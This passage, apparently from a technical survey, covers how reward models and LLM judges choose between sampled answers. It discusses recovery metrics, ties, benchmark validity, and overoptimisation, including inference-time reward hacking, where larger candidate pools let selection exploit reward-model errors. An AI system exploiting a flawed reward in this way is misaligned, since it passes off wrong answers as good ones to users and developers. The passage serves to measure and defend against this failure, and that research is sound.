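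| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Here the overall correlation ranks the judges correctly, so it can still be useful for comparing judges on identical prompts and answers. It doesn't reliably predict recovery across different test sets. On 512 maths prompts with answers checked for correctness, an overall correlation of 0.38 went with a recovery of 30%. In a pilot that drew all four answers from Llama-3.3-70B, as a real best-of-n system would, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot's exact figures are unreliable because it had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as the measure of quality.

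Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg fitted increasing functions that mapped each judge's scores to the quality labels. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 points) because an increasing function keeps the answers in the same order.

### What direct comparison recovers from ties

GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 100-point scale. As a result, it gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, while the quality labels were equal in only 16.1%. A best-of-two system has to choose between tied answers at random.

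If a share t of pairs tie and the judge is right on a share c of the rest, pair accuracy is (1 − t)c + t/2, so

recovery = (1 − t)(2c − 1)

when every pair counts equally. A judge that ties on 60% of pairs can't recover more than 40% of the possible gain, however good its other choices are.

To test whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart, Landesberg gave it 7,000 pairs in a second format, with both answers in one prompt, and asked it to choose A, B or a tie.

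| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

By the formula above, cutting ties to 3.9% without changing accuracy on untied pairs would have raised recovery to about 48%, so most of the improvement came from reducing ties. When scoring answers separately, GPT-5 had given equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs for which the labels showed a better one. When it compared these answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of cases and was right 78.5% of the time.

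The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy controls that set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. These controls inflate recovery for both formats but don't explain the difference between them. If both formats got every control right, recovery without the controls would be roughly 15% for separate scores and 58% for direct comparison. A more serious limit is that Landesberg took the labels as given, so the results measure agreement with stored scores, which may themselves be biased.

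The advantage of direct comparison also disappeared in a stricter best-of-four test. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with four separate scores per prompt, 12.3% with all six direct comparisons, and 14.5% with only four comparisons. The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores, 68.6% with six comparisons, and 73.2% with four. Its recovery with separate scores was nearly four times its result on the main benchmark, so this small sample can't support a general claim. An analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite, with recovery rising from 20.7% with separate scores to 51.3% with direct comparisons, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. For best-of-two, the 7,000-pair test is the most relevant and by far the largest, but a developer should still test both formats with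 the judge and answers the system will use.

### Scalar reward models rarely tie

Overall correlation is at least as poor a guide for a scalar reward model, because nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss makes a prompt's mean reward track the quality of its answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in reward scores from six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 validation set. For human ratings of the same answers, the share was about zero.

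Exact ties are much less of a problem, because a reward model's score can take many values and two different answers seldom get the same one. However, the difference between the two scores can be too small to mean anything.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings and found that the new versions ranked 15% to 19% of pairs of answers to the same prompt differently from the originals. On those pairs, the system's choice would depend on which training run the developer happened to keep.

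The wording of the prompt can also change how a reward model ranks answers. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had reward models rank four answers under three phrasings of the same request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B produced the same ranking for all three phrasings in only 58% of cases. A choice between two answers should be more stable, because two answers have fewer possible orders than four.

A tiny margin can do more harm than a tie. A coin toss picks the right answer in half of the tied mixed pairs, but a small style bonus, like the one for the empty closing remark in the Schrödinger's cat example, can tip all near-equal pairs toward the same style. If the wrong answers have that style more often than the right ones, pair accuracy at small margins falls below 50%.

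Choices with larger margins are generally more reliable. *WildReward* (2026) fits a curve on half of RM-Bench's Normal split to convert margins to probabilities, tests it on the other half, and finds that the margin is a good guide to confidence. But the same raw margin can mean different things for different reward models, and a leaderboard won't show which models have trustworthy margins. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares reward models' predicted probabilities with their actual accuracy on RewardBench 2. Models with well-calibrated probabilities tended to score well on the benchmark, but the relationship was imperfect.

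A margin that predicts errors still needn't show where help is worth paying for, and for Landesberg's LLM judges it barely did.

### Benchmarks that resemble the choice

A benchmark for best-of-two selection should compare answers to the same prompt, and those answers should differ the way two answers sampled from one model do. Benchmarks that mainly rank whole models can miss poor choices between individual answers. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues compared reward models with human votes on hard Chatbot Arena prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but agreed with people on only 56.6% of individual pairs. Errors on single pairs largely cancel when a ranking averages over thousands of them, but this doesn't help a user who gets the wrong one of two answers.

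*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score the one good answer above all three bad ones. Random choice would get 25%, compared with 50% in a test with two answers, so weak models are less likely to score well by luck.

The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives 3.0 to "red", 1.0 to "green" and 0.8 to "brown". The order is correct, but the arbitrary gap between "red" and "green" is ten times the gap between "green" and the wrong answer, "brown". A slightly longer or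 more confident answer of "brown" could easily outscore "green".

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the published table, 84.1%. It scores 98.4% in the Focus domain, where the bad answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions and 77.6% on maths. The average combines some easy comparisons with much harder ones. The model scores 81.2% on Ties, below several models with lower averages.

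Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models choose answers in practice. They drew 16 answers per prompt from one language model on seven existing tests and had 113 reward models choose among them. Average benchmark scores and average selection results had a correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that the benchmark separates strong reward models from weak ones. Because the models varied so widely, the correlation is weaker evidence about which of two leading models to use, or how either would do on one particular task.

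Best-of-four scores are not comparable with pair accuracies, because random guessing is right 25% of the time with four answers and 50% with two. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, which tests whether a reward model picks the answer in the style the user wants, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right on 70.0% of pairs but found the best of four only 49.2% of the time. A developer who needs to choose between two answers should not read that 49.2% as worse than chance. Harder lists can still be a better test than pairs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *RMB* that accuracy on lists of several answers tracked reward models' best-of-n results on other benchmarks more closely than pair accuracy did.

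PPE, the benchmark Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), comes closest to the real task. They used four language models and five existing benchmarks. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from a single model and checked them automatically against known results, program tests or explicit instructions. They dropped prompts on which all answers were right or all were wrong, and usually also those with less than 10% or more than 90% correct. From the answers to each remaining prompt, they formed five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer.

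These pairs contain natural mistakes in the model's usual style, and they are hard. The best reward model in the original results, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% over the five tests, which corresponds to a recovery of 38%. The table shows how much the result for one older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, depends on the test:

| Test | Answers compared | Accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
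| Zhou and colleagues, helpfulness pairs | Better and worse answers from 14 models | 78.1% | 50% |
| RM-Bench, Normal split | Right and wrong answers in matching styles, mostly by GPT-4o | 74.7% | 50% |
| Malik and colleagues, average | One good and three bad answers in most domains | 73.1% | 25% |
| Frick and colleagues, average | Right and wrong answers from the same model | 61% | 50% |

The tests also differ in subject and labelling, so the source of the answers can't explain the whole difference. But a developer who expected 78% and got 61% would see 22% recovery instead of 56%.

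On the code problems, using either InternLM2-7B-Reward or Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to choose between two answers from the same model would have been slightly worse than showing the first answer. InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the correct answer in 44% of mixed pairs, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did so in 49%. The wrong program was usually the longer one, so a baseline that prefers the longer answer was right in only 31% of these pairs. RM-Bench's code problems don't test for this, since their correct and wrong answers have nearly the same average length.

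PPE has a different distortion because it takes the same number of pairs from every prompt, whereas the gain formula counts every mixed pair once. Leaving out very easy and very hard prompts reduces this distortion.

A selector can also match another's benchmark score and still be useless for selection. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for image captions that scored 68.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, the same as a version trained on different wrong captions. When the first model chose the best of 16 captions, it did no better than random choice in any of the four settings tested.

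### Filtering across prompts needs the prompt mean

The prompt mean does matter in another common use of reward models. A developer may want to keep only the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool of answers to many prompts, for instance as training data. Answers to different prompts then compete with each other, and if the scores for one prompt are all too high, its answers displace better answers to other prompts.

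Suppose the pool has two answers to each of two prompts, with quality 4 and 3 for the first prompt and 2 and 1 for the second, and the developer keeps two of the four. If the reward model correctly estimates the average quality of each prompt's answers and also ranks them correctly, the developer keeps the 4 and the 3, which average 3.5. If it only ranks answers correctly within each prompt, the developer might keep the 4 and the 2, which average 3.

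Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training versions of the same model with different losses. One version learned both the average human rating for each prompt and the differences in rating between its answers. Another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version was better at choosing between two answers, with a pair accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. But it was worse at filtering, since the 30% of answers it scored highest had an average rating 0.118 points lower than the first version's top 30%, on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4.

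They also adjusted the scores of existing reward models by subtracting an offset for each prompt, calculated from the average score of newly generated reference answers. Both answers to a prompt get the same offset, so this can't change which of the two is chosen. But it lowered the average rating of the top 30% of answers for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest loss was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, where half of the selected answers changed. The dropped answers had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements 2.65.

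The per-prompt means therefore contained useful information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require them to. It is less clear how much this matters for the final product, because a preliminary test found no difference between language models trained on the two kinds of filtered data.

### Auditing a selector on its own generator's answers

The safest test of a best-of-two system uses the pairs that the system will actually have to choose between:

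1. Take a random sample of the prompts the system will receive, and draw two answers to each from the language model in use, with the same instructions and sampling settings.
2. Establish which answers are correct without using the selector. For maths and code an automatic check may be enough. For other tasks, people should grade the answers without knowing the scores.
3. Run the selector exactly as in the finished system, including its rule for ties and, for an LLM judge, its handling of answer order.
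4. Compare accuracy under random, actual and perfect selection, and calculate recovery.

Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, 450 get two correct answers, 300 get one correct and one wrong, and 250 get two wrong. Choosing at random gives a correct answer on an average of 600 prompts (450 plus half of the 300), and perfect choice gives one on 750. A selector that picks the correct answer in 190 of the 300 mixed pairs is right on 640 prompts. Its accuracy is 64% and its pair accuracy is 63%, but its recovery, the share it achieves of the possible gain over random choice, is 40/150, or 27%.

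Only the 300 mixed pairs test the selector, so the results are less certain than they would be if all 1,000 prompts counted. The 95% interval is about 58% to 69% for pair accuracy and 16% to 38% for recovery. Distinguishing a pair accuracy of 55% from a coin toss requires nearly 400 mixed pairs, or about 1,300 prompts at the same rate of mixed pairs.

Drawing more answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed. If three of eight answers are correct, they form 3 × 5 = 15 mixed pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Each mixed pair should again count once, but 15 pairs from one prompt carry less information than 15 from different prompts because they reuse the same answers and share the prompt's difficulty. Landesberg accounted for this by resampling whole prompts when calculating confidence intervals.

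Measuring recovery directly is better than inferring it from a correlation. Landesberg's guide for best-of-four gives 0.17 as the within-prompt correlation needed for 25% recovery, but the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21.0%.

The average can also hide a group of pairs on which the selector does worse than chance. In the example, the wrong answer might be the longer one in 120 of the 300 mixed pairs. If the selector is right on 50 of these and on 140 of the other 180, its pair accuracy is 42% in the first group and 78% in the second. Sorting the mixed pairs by margin can reveal the same problem in pairs whose scores are nearly equal. If accuracy at the smallest margins is close to 50%, the selector is effectively guessing there. If it is clearly lower, and stays lower on a fresh sample, choosing at random would work better on those pairs.

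## What changes with more candidates, or when the chosen answers are used for training?

An answer that the reward model badly overrates will win almost any comparison, so the risk of choosing one depends on how likely it is to be among the candidates. Such an answer is unlikely to appear among two candidates but can be nearly certain to appear among hundreds.

Choosing the best of n answers multiplies the probability of an answer at score percentile u (written from 0 to 1) by n·u^(n−1), which for two answers is the factor 2u given earlier. The winner therefore comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is 2% for two answers and 47% for 64. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward model goes wrong only in the top share δ of scores, its errors change average quality by at most the probability that the winner comes from that share,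 1 − (1 − δ)^n, times the gap between the best and worst possible quality.

Suppose the chance that an answer is correct rises steadily from 40% at the lowest score to 80% at the highest, except that a flaw in the reward model gives the top 1% of scores to wrong answers.

| Answers drawn | Winner comes from the flawed top 1% | Accuracy with the flaw | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
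| 2 | 2.0% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 69.6% | 74.3% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 65.8% | 77.6% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 41.5% | 79.4% |

The flaw causes a loss of 1.6 points with two answers and 38 points with 64. But having few candidates protects only against rare errors among the very highest-scoring answers. A preference for lists that affects every pair causes its full harm with just two answers.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mechanism in simulated robots. A verifier predicted the result of each candidate action, with errors deliberately added to the predicted positions of objects, and the rule picked only actions that the verifier classified as safe. At the same saved moments, the number of actually unsafe picks rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

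### How researchers first measured overoptimisation

The standard early measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from OpenAI in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They trained smaller reward models on pairs that the gold model had labelled, then selected answers with the small models and scored the winners with the gold one. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, following

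R = d(α − βd) = αd − βd²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = α/(2β). The researchers settled on this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000. Going from 2 answers to 60,000 multiplies the helpful term αd by about 7 and the harmful term βd² by about 52, which is another way to see why the problem is mild at two.

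Larger reward models and more training pairs gave higher gold scores, but the researchers found no clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. It models the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. In the paper's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and much smaller reward models chose the best of n answers, with n up to 8,192. The largest gain across all values of n followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Either way, the gain grows slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raised √(log M) by only 40%.

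For two answers, K is 0.19, so the number of answers, rather than the amount of data, sets the theoretical ceiling. That ceiling is 0.62 standard deviations of quality, close to the 0.56 that perfect selection achieves. More data can still help a real reward model get closer to the ceiling.

### Four curves and the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true quality while the reward score and the KL divergence keep rising. The hacking threshold is the setting beyond which this happens, which is six answers in the example above.

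Their theorem says that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It requires true quality to be bounded and puts two conditions on the selection method. Raising n must shift probability steadily towards higher scores, and the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with n must increase with its score. Best-of-n meets both, because that rate is 1/n + log u. Four curves are then possible, and the paper tells them apart by how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the range:

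| True quality as n grows | At the lowest scores, quality | At the highest scores, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Improves throughout | rises with the score | rises with the score |
| Improves, then declines (reward hacking) | rises | falls |
| Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") | falls | rises |
| Declines throughout | falls | falls |

The theorem is too strong for reward models whose errors fall in several separate score ranges. Suppose answers in the bottom half of scores are wrong, those from there to the 99th percentile are right, those from there to the 99.99th are wrong, and the top 0.01% are right. The chosen answer is then right 49% of the time with one candidate, 93% with six, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker version that holds in this case too. It states that the average true quality of the chosen answer changes direction no more often as the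 number of candidates grows than true quality does as the score rises. The four curves are therefore a complete list only if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

Going from one answer to two raises average quality exactly when quality and score percentile are positively correlated over all answers to the prompt. If answers are either right or wrong, this is the same as the earlier condition that pair accuracy exceeds one half. The ends of the range also don't determine whether this first step raises average quality.

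Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold by taking a sample of answers with known true quality and solving for the n at which a further increase no longer improves quality. They tested this on small reward models trained on another reward model's labels, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted. In some runs, quality rose and then fell as n increased, and the method found the peak. Where selecting by the reward model's scores lowered quality from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

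### Is best-of-n a good rule?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n is suboptimal. They assume that true quality is a number on a bounded scale and that the goal is to maximise its average. They measure the reward model by ε², its average squared error on the language model's own answers. They also need the language model to produce good answers often enough. They measure this by taking a hypothetical better model and averaging, over its answers, how many times more likely it is than the language model to produce each one.

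Under these assumptions, the best possible guarantee is a loss proportional to ε. Best-of-n can guarantee only a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n, so cutting ε to a thousandth of its value cuts the bound on the loss to only a hundredth. Best-of-n falls short because raising n finds better answers but also exposes the choice to more of the reward model's errors. It matches the better rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, if no single answer is vastly more likely under the better model than under the model that generates the candidates, but Huang and colleagues expect that condition to be rare.

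Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is the reward score, β sets the degree of caution and λ is a cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1. The system then draws answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. An extremely high score earns a proportionally larger weight but no automatic win. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

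In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions, although Block is an author of both papers. They aim for a high win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh one from the same language model. They measure the reward model's error by the share of answer pairs it puts in the wrong order, rather than by squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error without changing any choice. They also use a looser measure of how well the language model covers good answers. With these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse.

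The results don't contradict each other. Best-of-n fails in the first analysis because of rare answers whose quality the reward model gets very wrong. These answers can change average quality a lot, but they barely affect the win rate because each one loses only a single comparison. When answers are either right or wrong, maximizing average quality is the same as maximizing win rate, and well-tuned best-of-n is optimal in both papers. The choice of goal matters when quality varies by degree. If a dangerous medical answer is much worse than a slightly clumsy one, average quality is the more sensible goal.

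Both sides accept that best-of-n eventually fails as n grows. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 64 and M = 8, the system picks at random among the top eight. If M stays at 8, drawing more answers no longer makes the selection more extreme. With N = 2, the rule reduces to ordinary best-of-two or a random choice, depending on M. The bounds in both papers leave constants unspecified, so they don't show how well best-of-two works in a particular system.

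### Softer choices and penalties for unfamiliar answers

Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues recommend as a hedge, picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). With two answers, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability σ(β × margin). In the February example the margin is 0.8, so the system shows answer A 69% of the time if β = 1 and 83% if β = 2. At β = 0 it picks each answer half the time, and as β grows it approaches ordinary selection, which always picks the higher-scoring answer.

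If the higher-scoring answer in a mixed pair is correct with probability a, soft selection is correct with probability

½ + (a − ½)(2σ(β × margin) − 1)

The last factor lies between 0 and 1, so softening moves the accuracy towards 50% but never past it. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.8, an accuracy of 80% falls to 61% and an accuracy of 45% rises to 48%. Softening therefore reduces the harm from a selector that is less than 50% accurate, but the selector still does worse than showing the first answer.

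When overall pair accuracy is below one half, softening can produce a gain only if the selector is right more than half the time at large margins, because softening weakens choices with small margins most. Suppose 60% of mixed pairs have small margins and an accuracy of 40%, and the rest have large margins and an accuracy of 60%. Ordinary selection is right on 48% of mixed pairs. If softening keeps a tenth of the difference from 50% accuracy at small margins and four fifths of it at large ones, overall accuracy rises to 52.6%. Choosing at random at small margins and by score at large ones would give 54%, so even here a threshold on the margin beats softening.

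Softening can help more with many candidates, where the top score is often a mistake and the next few may be sound. Khattar and colleagues tested it with 75 candidates and two kinds of error in the robot's simulated movements. The best settings raised the share of tasks completed safely from about 48% to between 52% and 53%, compared with 44% without selection. Very soft selection lost most of the gain. When the errors were in the predicted positions of objects, the improvement was only 1.3 points. Each setting had 600 episodes, so chance could explain part of these differences.

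Unlike softening, a penalty for unfamiliar answers can reverse the order of two answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they use its squared prediction error, α, as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then pick the answer with the highest r − λα. In best-of-two, this overturns the reward model's choice when the penalty λα for that answer exceeds the other answer's penalty by more than the margin.

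The experiments used a small Llama model and a reward model called OASST. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidate answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
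| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training questions supplied the typical answers, and also helped on the other two sets. But on those two sets, ignoring the reward score worked best. The reward model was evidently unreliable there, and a stronger one would leave the penalty less to correct. Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because the penalty counts against an unusual but correct solution and does nothing about a common mistake.

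### Predicting harm from the highest scores

Gui and colleagues trace the different curves to the kinds of mistake the reward model makes. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, with quality bounded, and work out what happens as n grows:

| Error in the score | Quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Keeps improving towards the best possible |
| Laplace distribution, with somewhat more large errors | Improves, then levels off |
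| Heavy-tailed, with occasional huge errors | Improves, then returns to that of a single random answer |
| Normal, but with the largest errors on poor answers | Can end below that of a single random answer |

When the errors in the scores are normally distributed, huge errors are so rare that an extreme score is still evidence of quality. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score nearly always comes from a huge error. Any answer can have such an error, so the winner is no better than an answer picked at random. If poor answers have the most erratic scores, they get the extreme ones, and the winner tends to be a poor answer. In one such simulation, quality declined when there were many candidates, even though the selector's rank accuracy was 82.8%. Good accuracy on pairs is therefore a reason to trust a selector with two candidates, but weak evidence of how well it will choose among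 512.

Gui and colleagues detect the problem by comparing the average quality of the highest-scoring answers with that of all answers to the same prompts. If the top answers are worse than average, they cap n. They tried this on the PPE benchmark's sets of 32 answers, choosing the cap on one half of the data and testing it on the other. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and occurred only in code generation. The comparison and rank accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a cap would help.

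If n stays at two, a developer who has already measured pair accuracy on the system's own answers gains little from this check. The check is useful before raising n, because it shows which values of n are at risk. It requires answers of known quality, and testing with 32 answers per prompt cannot show what would happen with 100.

### When selected answers become training data

Training can undo the protection of having only two candidates. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains the language model to imitate the winners of best-of-two selection, using the same reward model each time. If the imitation were perfect, the reward model would choose in the second round between two answers that were each like the winner of a first-round comparison, so its choice would be like the highest-scoring of four answers from the original model. After k rounds, the trained model's answers would be like those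 chosen by best-of-2^k selection from the original model.

Six rounds would thus equal best-of-64. In the first example of this section, accuracy would rise to about 69% in the second and third rounds and fall to 41.5% by the sixth. The doubling limit from earlier applies again in each round, so a type of error that starts in 1% of answers could reach 47% after six rounds. In real training, the model imitates the chosen answers imperfectly, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the errors build up in the same direction as long as the reward model keeps favoring them.

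Retraining the reward model between rounds helps reduce overoptimisation. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the retrained models came closer to the gold one. Improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Starting each round from the original language model was the most robust option, though it left less room for improvement. The gold model supplied the new labels in these simulations, so retraining had an outside source of correction, which it lacks if the selector labels its own new pairs.

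The mathematics in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows what happens then. The paper considers pairs in which the winner of a best-of-n draw is the chosen answer and the rejected one is an independent draw. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training gives each answer the score

r = (n − 1) log F + constant

where F is the answer's percentile in the labeller's ranking and is assumed to vary smoothly. The learned scores therefore reproduce that ranking. The paper assumes an error-free labeller, so the result is reassuring there. If the labeller is an imperfect reward model, the same formula implies that the new model learns its ranking, mistakes included, and that more pairs only make the copy more exact.

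The next model can also become more confident than the original reward model. When the rejected answer comes from the same draw as the chosen one, as in best-of-two, and the labels are always consistent, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin between the two answers. In the February example, the original reward model gave answer A a 69% chance of being preferred, but a label that records only A's win pushes the next model towards 100%.

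Drawing more answers for each training pair widens the margin between the paired answers, so each label is more informative, but it leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers. The paper therefore recommends drawing more answers when labels are scarce and fewer when generating answers is the bottleneck.

A selector's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well it will train a model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used LLM judges to train language models to write stories. In each round, the current model wrote two new stories for a prompt, a judge picked the better one, and training made the winner more likely relative to the loser. Some judges reasoned in writing before their verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched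 settings the verdict-only judges trained the better model, as rated by a larger gold judge. At their peaks, the two groups of trained models differed by an average of 126 Elo points, a win rate of about 67%. By the end of training, the models trained by reasoning judges had fallen 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the others.

More training could also make a reward model more accurate but less useful for training the model that writes the answers. In one series, a reward model with 79.2% accuracy produced a better answer-writing model than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

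The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the worse results. The gold judge is itself a verdict-only model and may share preferences with the judges that did well. In a small check with a different judge, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even.

In one of the settings where the gold judge rated verdict-only training higher, 94% of the resulting stories opened with the same line. The judges' accuracy tests could not have revealed this, because they used pairs of stories written by people. A developer who trains on selected answers therefore has to audit the selector again on the answers from each new version of the model, and look at many of those answers together as well as in pairs.

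## When does a second judge correct the reward model?

Suppose a reward model picks the correct answer in 75% of mixed pairs, an LLM judge does so in 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 mixed pairs, both pick the correct answer in 60 (0.75 × 0.80) and both pick the wrong one in 5 (0.25 × 0.20). They therefore agree on 65 pairs and are right in 92% of those.

The judge and the reward model disagree on the other 35 pairs. The judge is right on 20 of them and the reward model on 15, so a system that always sides with the judge gets 80 pairs right, the same as the judge alone. The choices they agree on are more reliable, but the two verdicts alone can't produce a better result than the better selector. If a third selector is right 75% of the time, independently of the other two, a majority vote gets 60 + 0.75 × 35 ≈ 86 pairs right.

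Calling a judge on every pair is expensive, so a system may send it only some of them. If the system sends a share q of its mixed pairs and follows the judge's choices on them, pair accuracy changes by q(b − a), where a is the reward model's accuracy on the pairs sent and b is the judge's. A judge that is less accurate than the reward model overall can still help if it is more accurate on the pairs it receives.

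### Errors that both selectors make

Real selectors often share a bias. Suppose the reward model and the judge both tend to pick longer answers, and the wrong answer is much longer in 20% of mixed pairs. On these pairs the reward model is right 30% of the time and the judge 40%. On the rest they are right 86.25% and 90% of the time, which keeps their overall accuracies at 75% and 80%.

| | Selectors agree | Right when they agree |
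|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 65% | 92% |
| Shared liking for length, all mixed pairs | 74% | 87% |
| Shared liking for length, pairs with a much longer wrong answer | 54% | 22% |

The selectors now agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they chose the better answer. When they agree on a pair whose wrong answer is much longer, they usually pick the wrong answer. Adding a third selector with the reward model's accuracies would raise the majority vote's accuracy to only 82%, compared with 86% when errors are independent.

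An ensemble of similar reward models has the same weakness. Suppose several models have equally large errors in their margins, and a share c of the error variance is common to all of them. Averaging m models leaves c + (1 − c)/m of the variance. With c = 0.6, five models leave 68%, and adding more can't bring it below 60%. Averaging can remove the noise that made Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retrained models rank 15% to 19% of pairs differently, but not a bias toward lists that every model learned from the same data. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites two earlier studies, one of them by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

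A judge that works differently from the reward model is more likely to make different errors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to compare two answers either immediately or after written reasoning. Their counts can be used to test whether the two methods' errors are independent on three benchmarks, including JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers.

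| Benchmark | Immediate verdict wrong | Reasoned verdict wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 12.4% | 7.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| JudgeBench | 35.4% | 27.9% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| RM-Bench | 19.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 7.8% |

On the first two benchmarks the errors were close to independent, even though the same model gave both verdicts. On RM-Bench, where style often favours the wrong answer, both verdicts were wrong more than three times as often as they would be if the errors were independent. This could be because style swayed both verdicts, or because some problems are hard for any judge. When the two verdicts agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 97% expected from independent errors.

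Models from different developers may not make independent errors either. Zhou asked a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model to judge wrong answers to school maths problems. All three accepted 581 of them, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Three judges all accepted 16.4% of wrong computer programs, 2.38 times the rate expected from independent errors.

### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a judge

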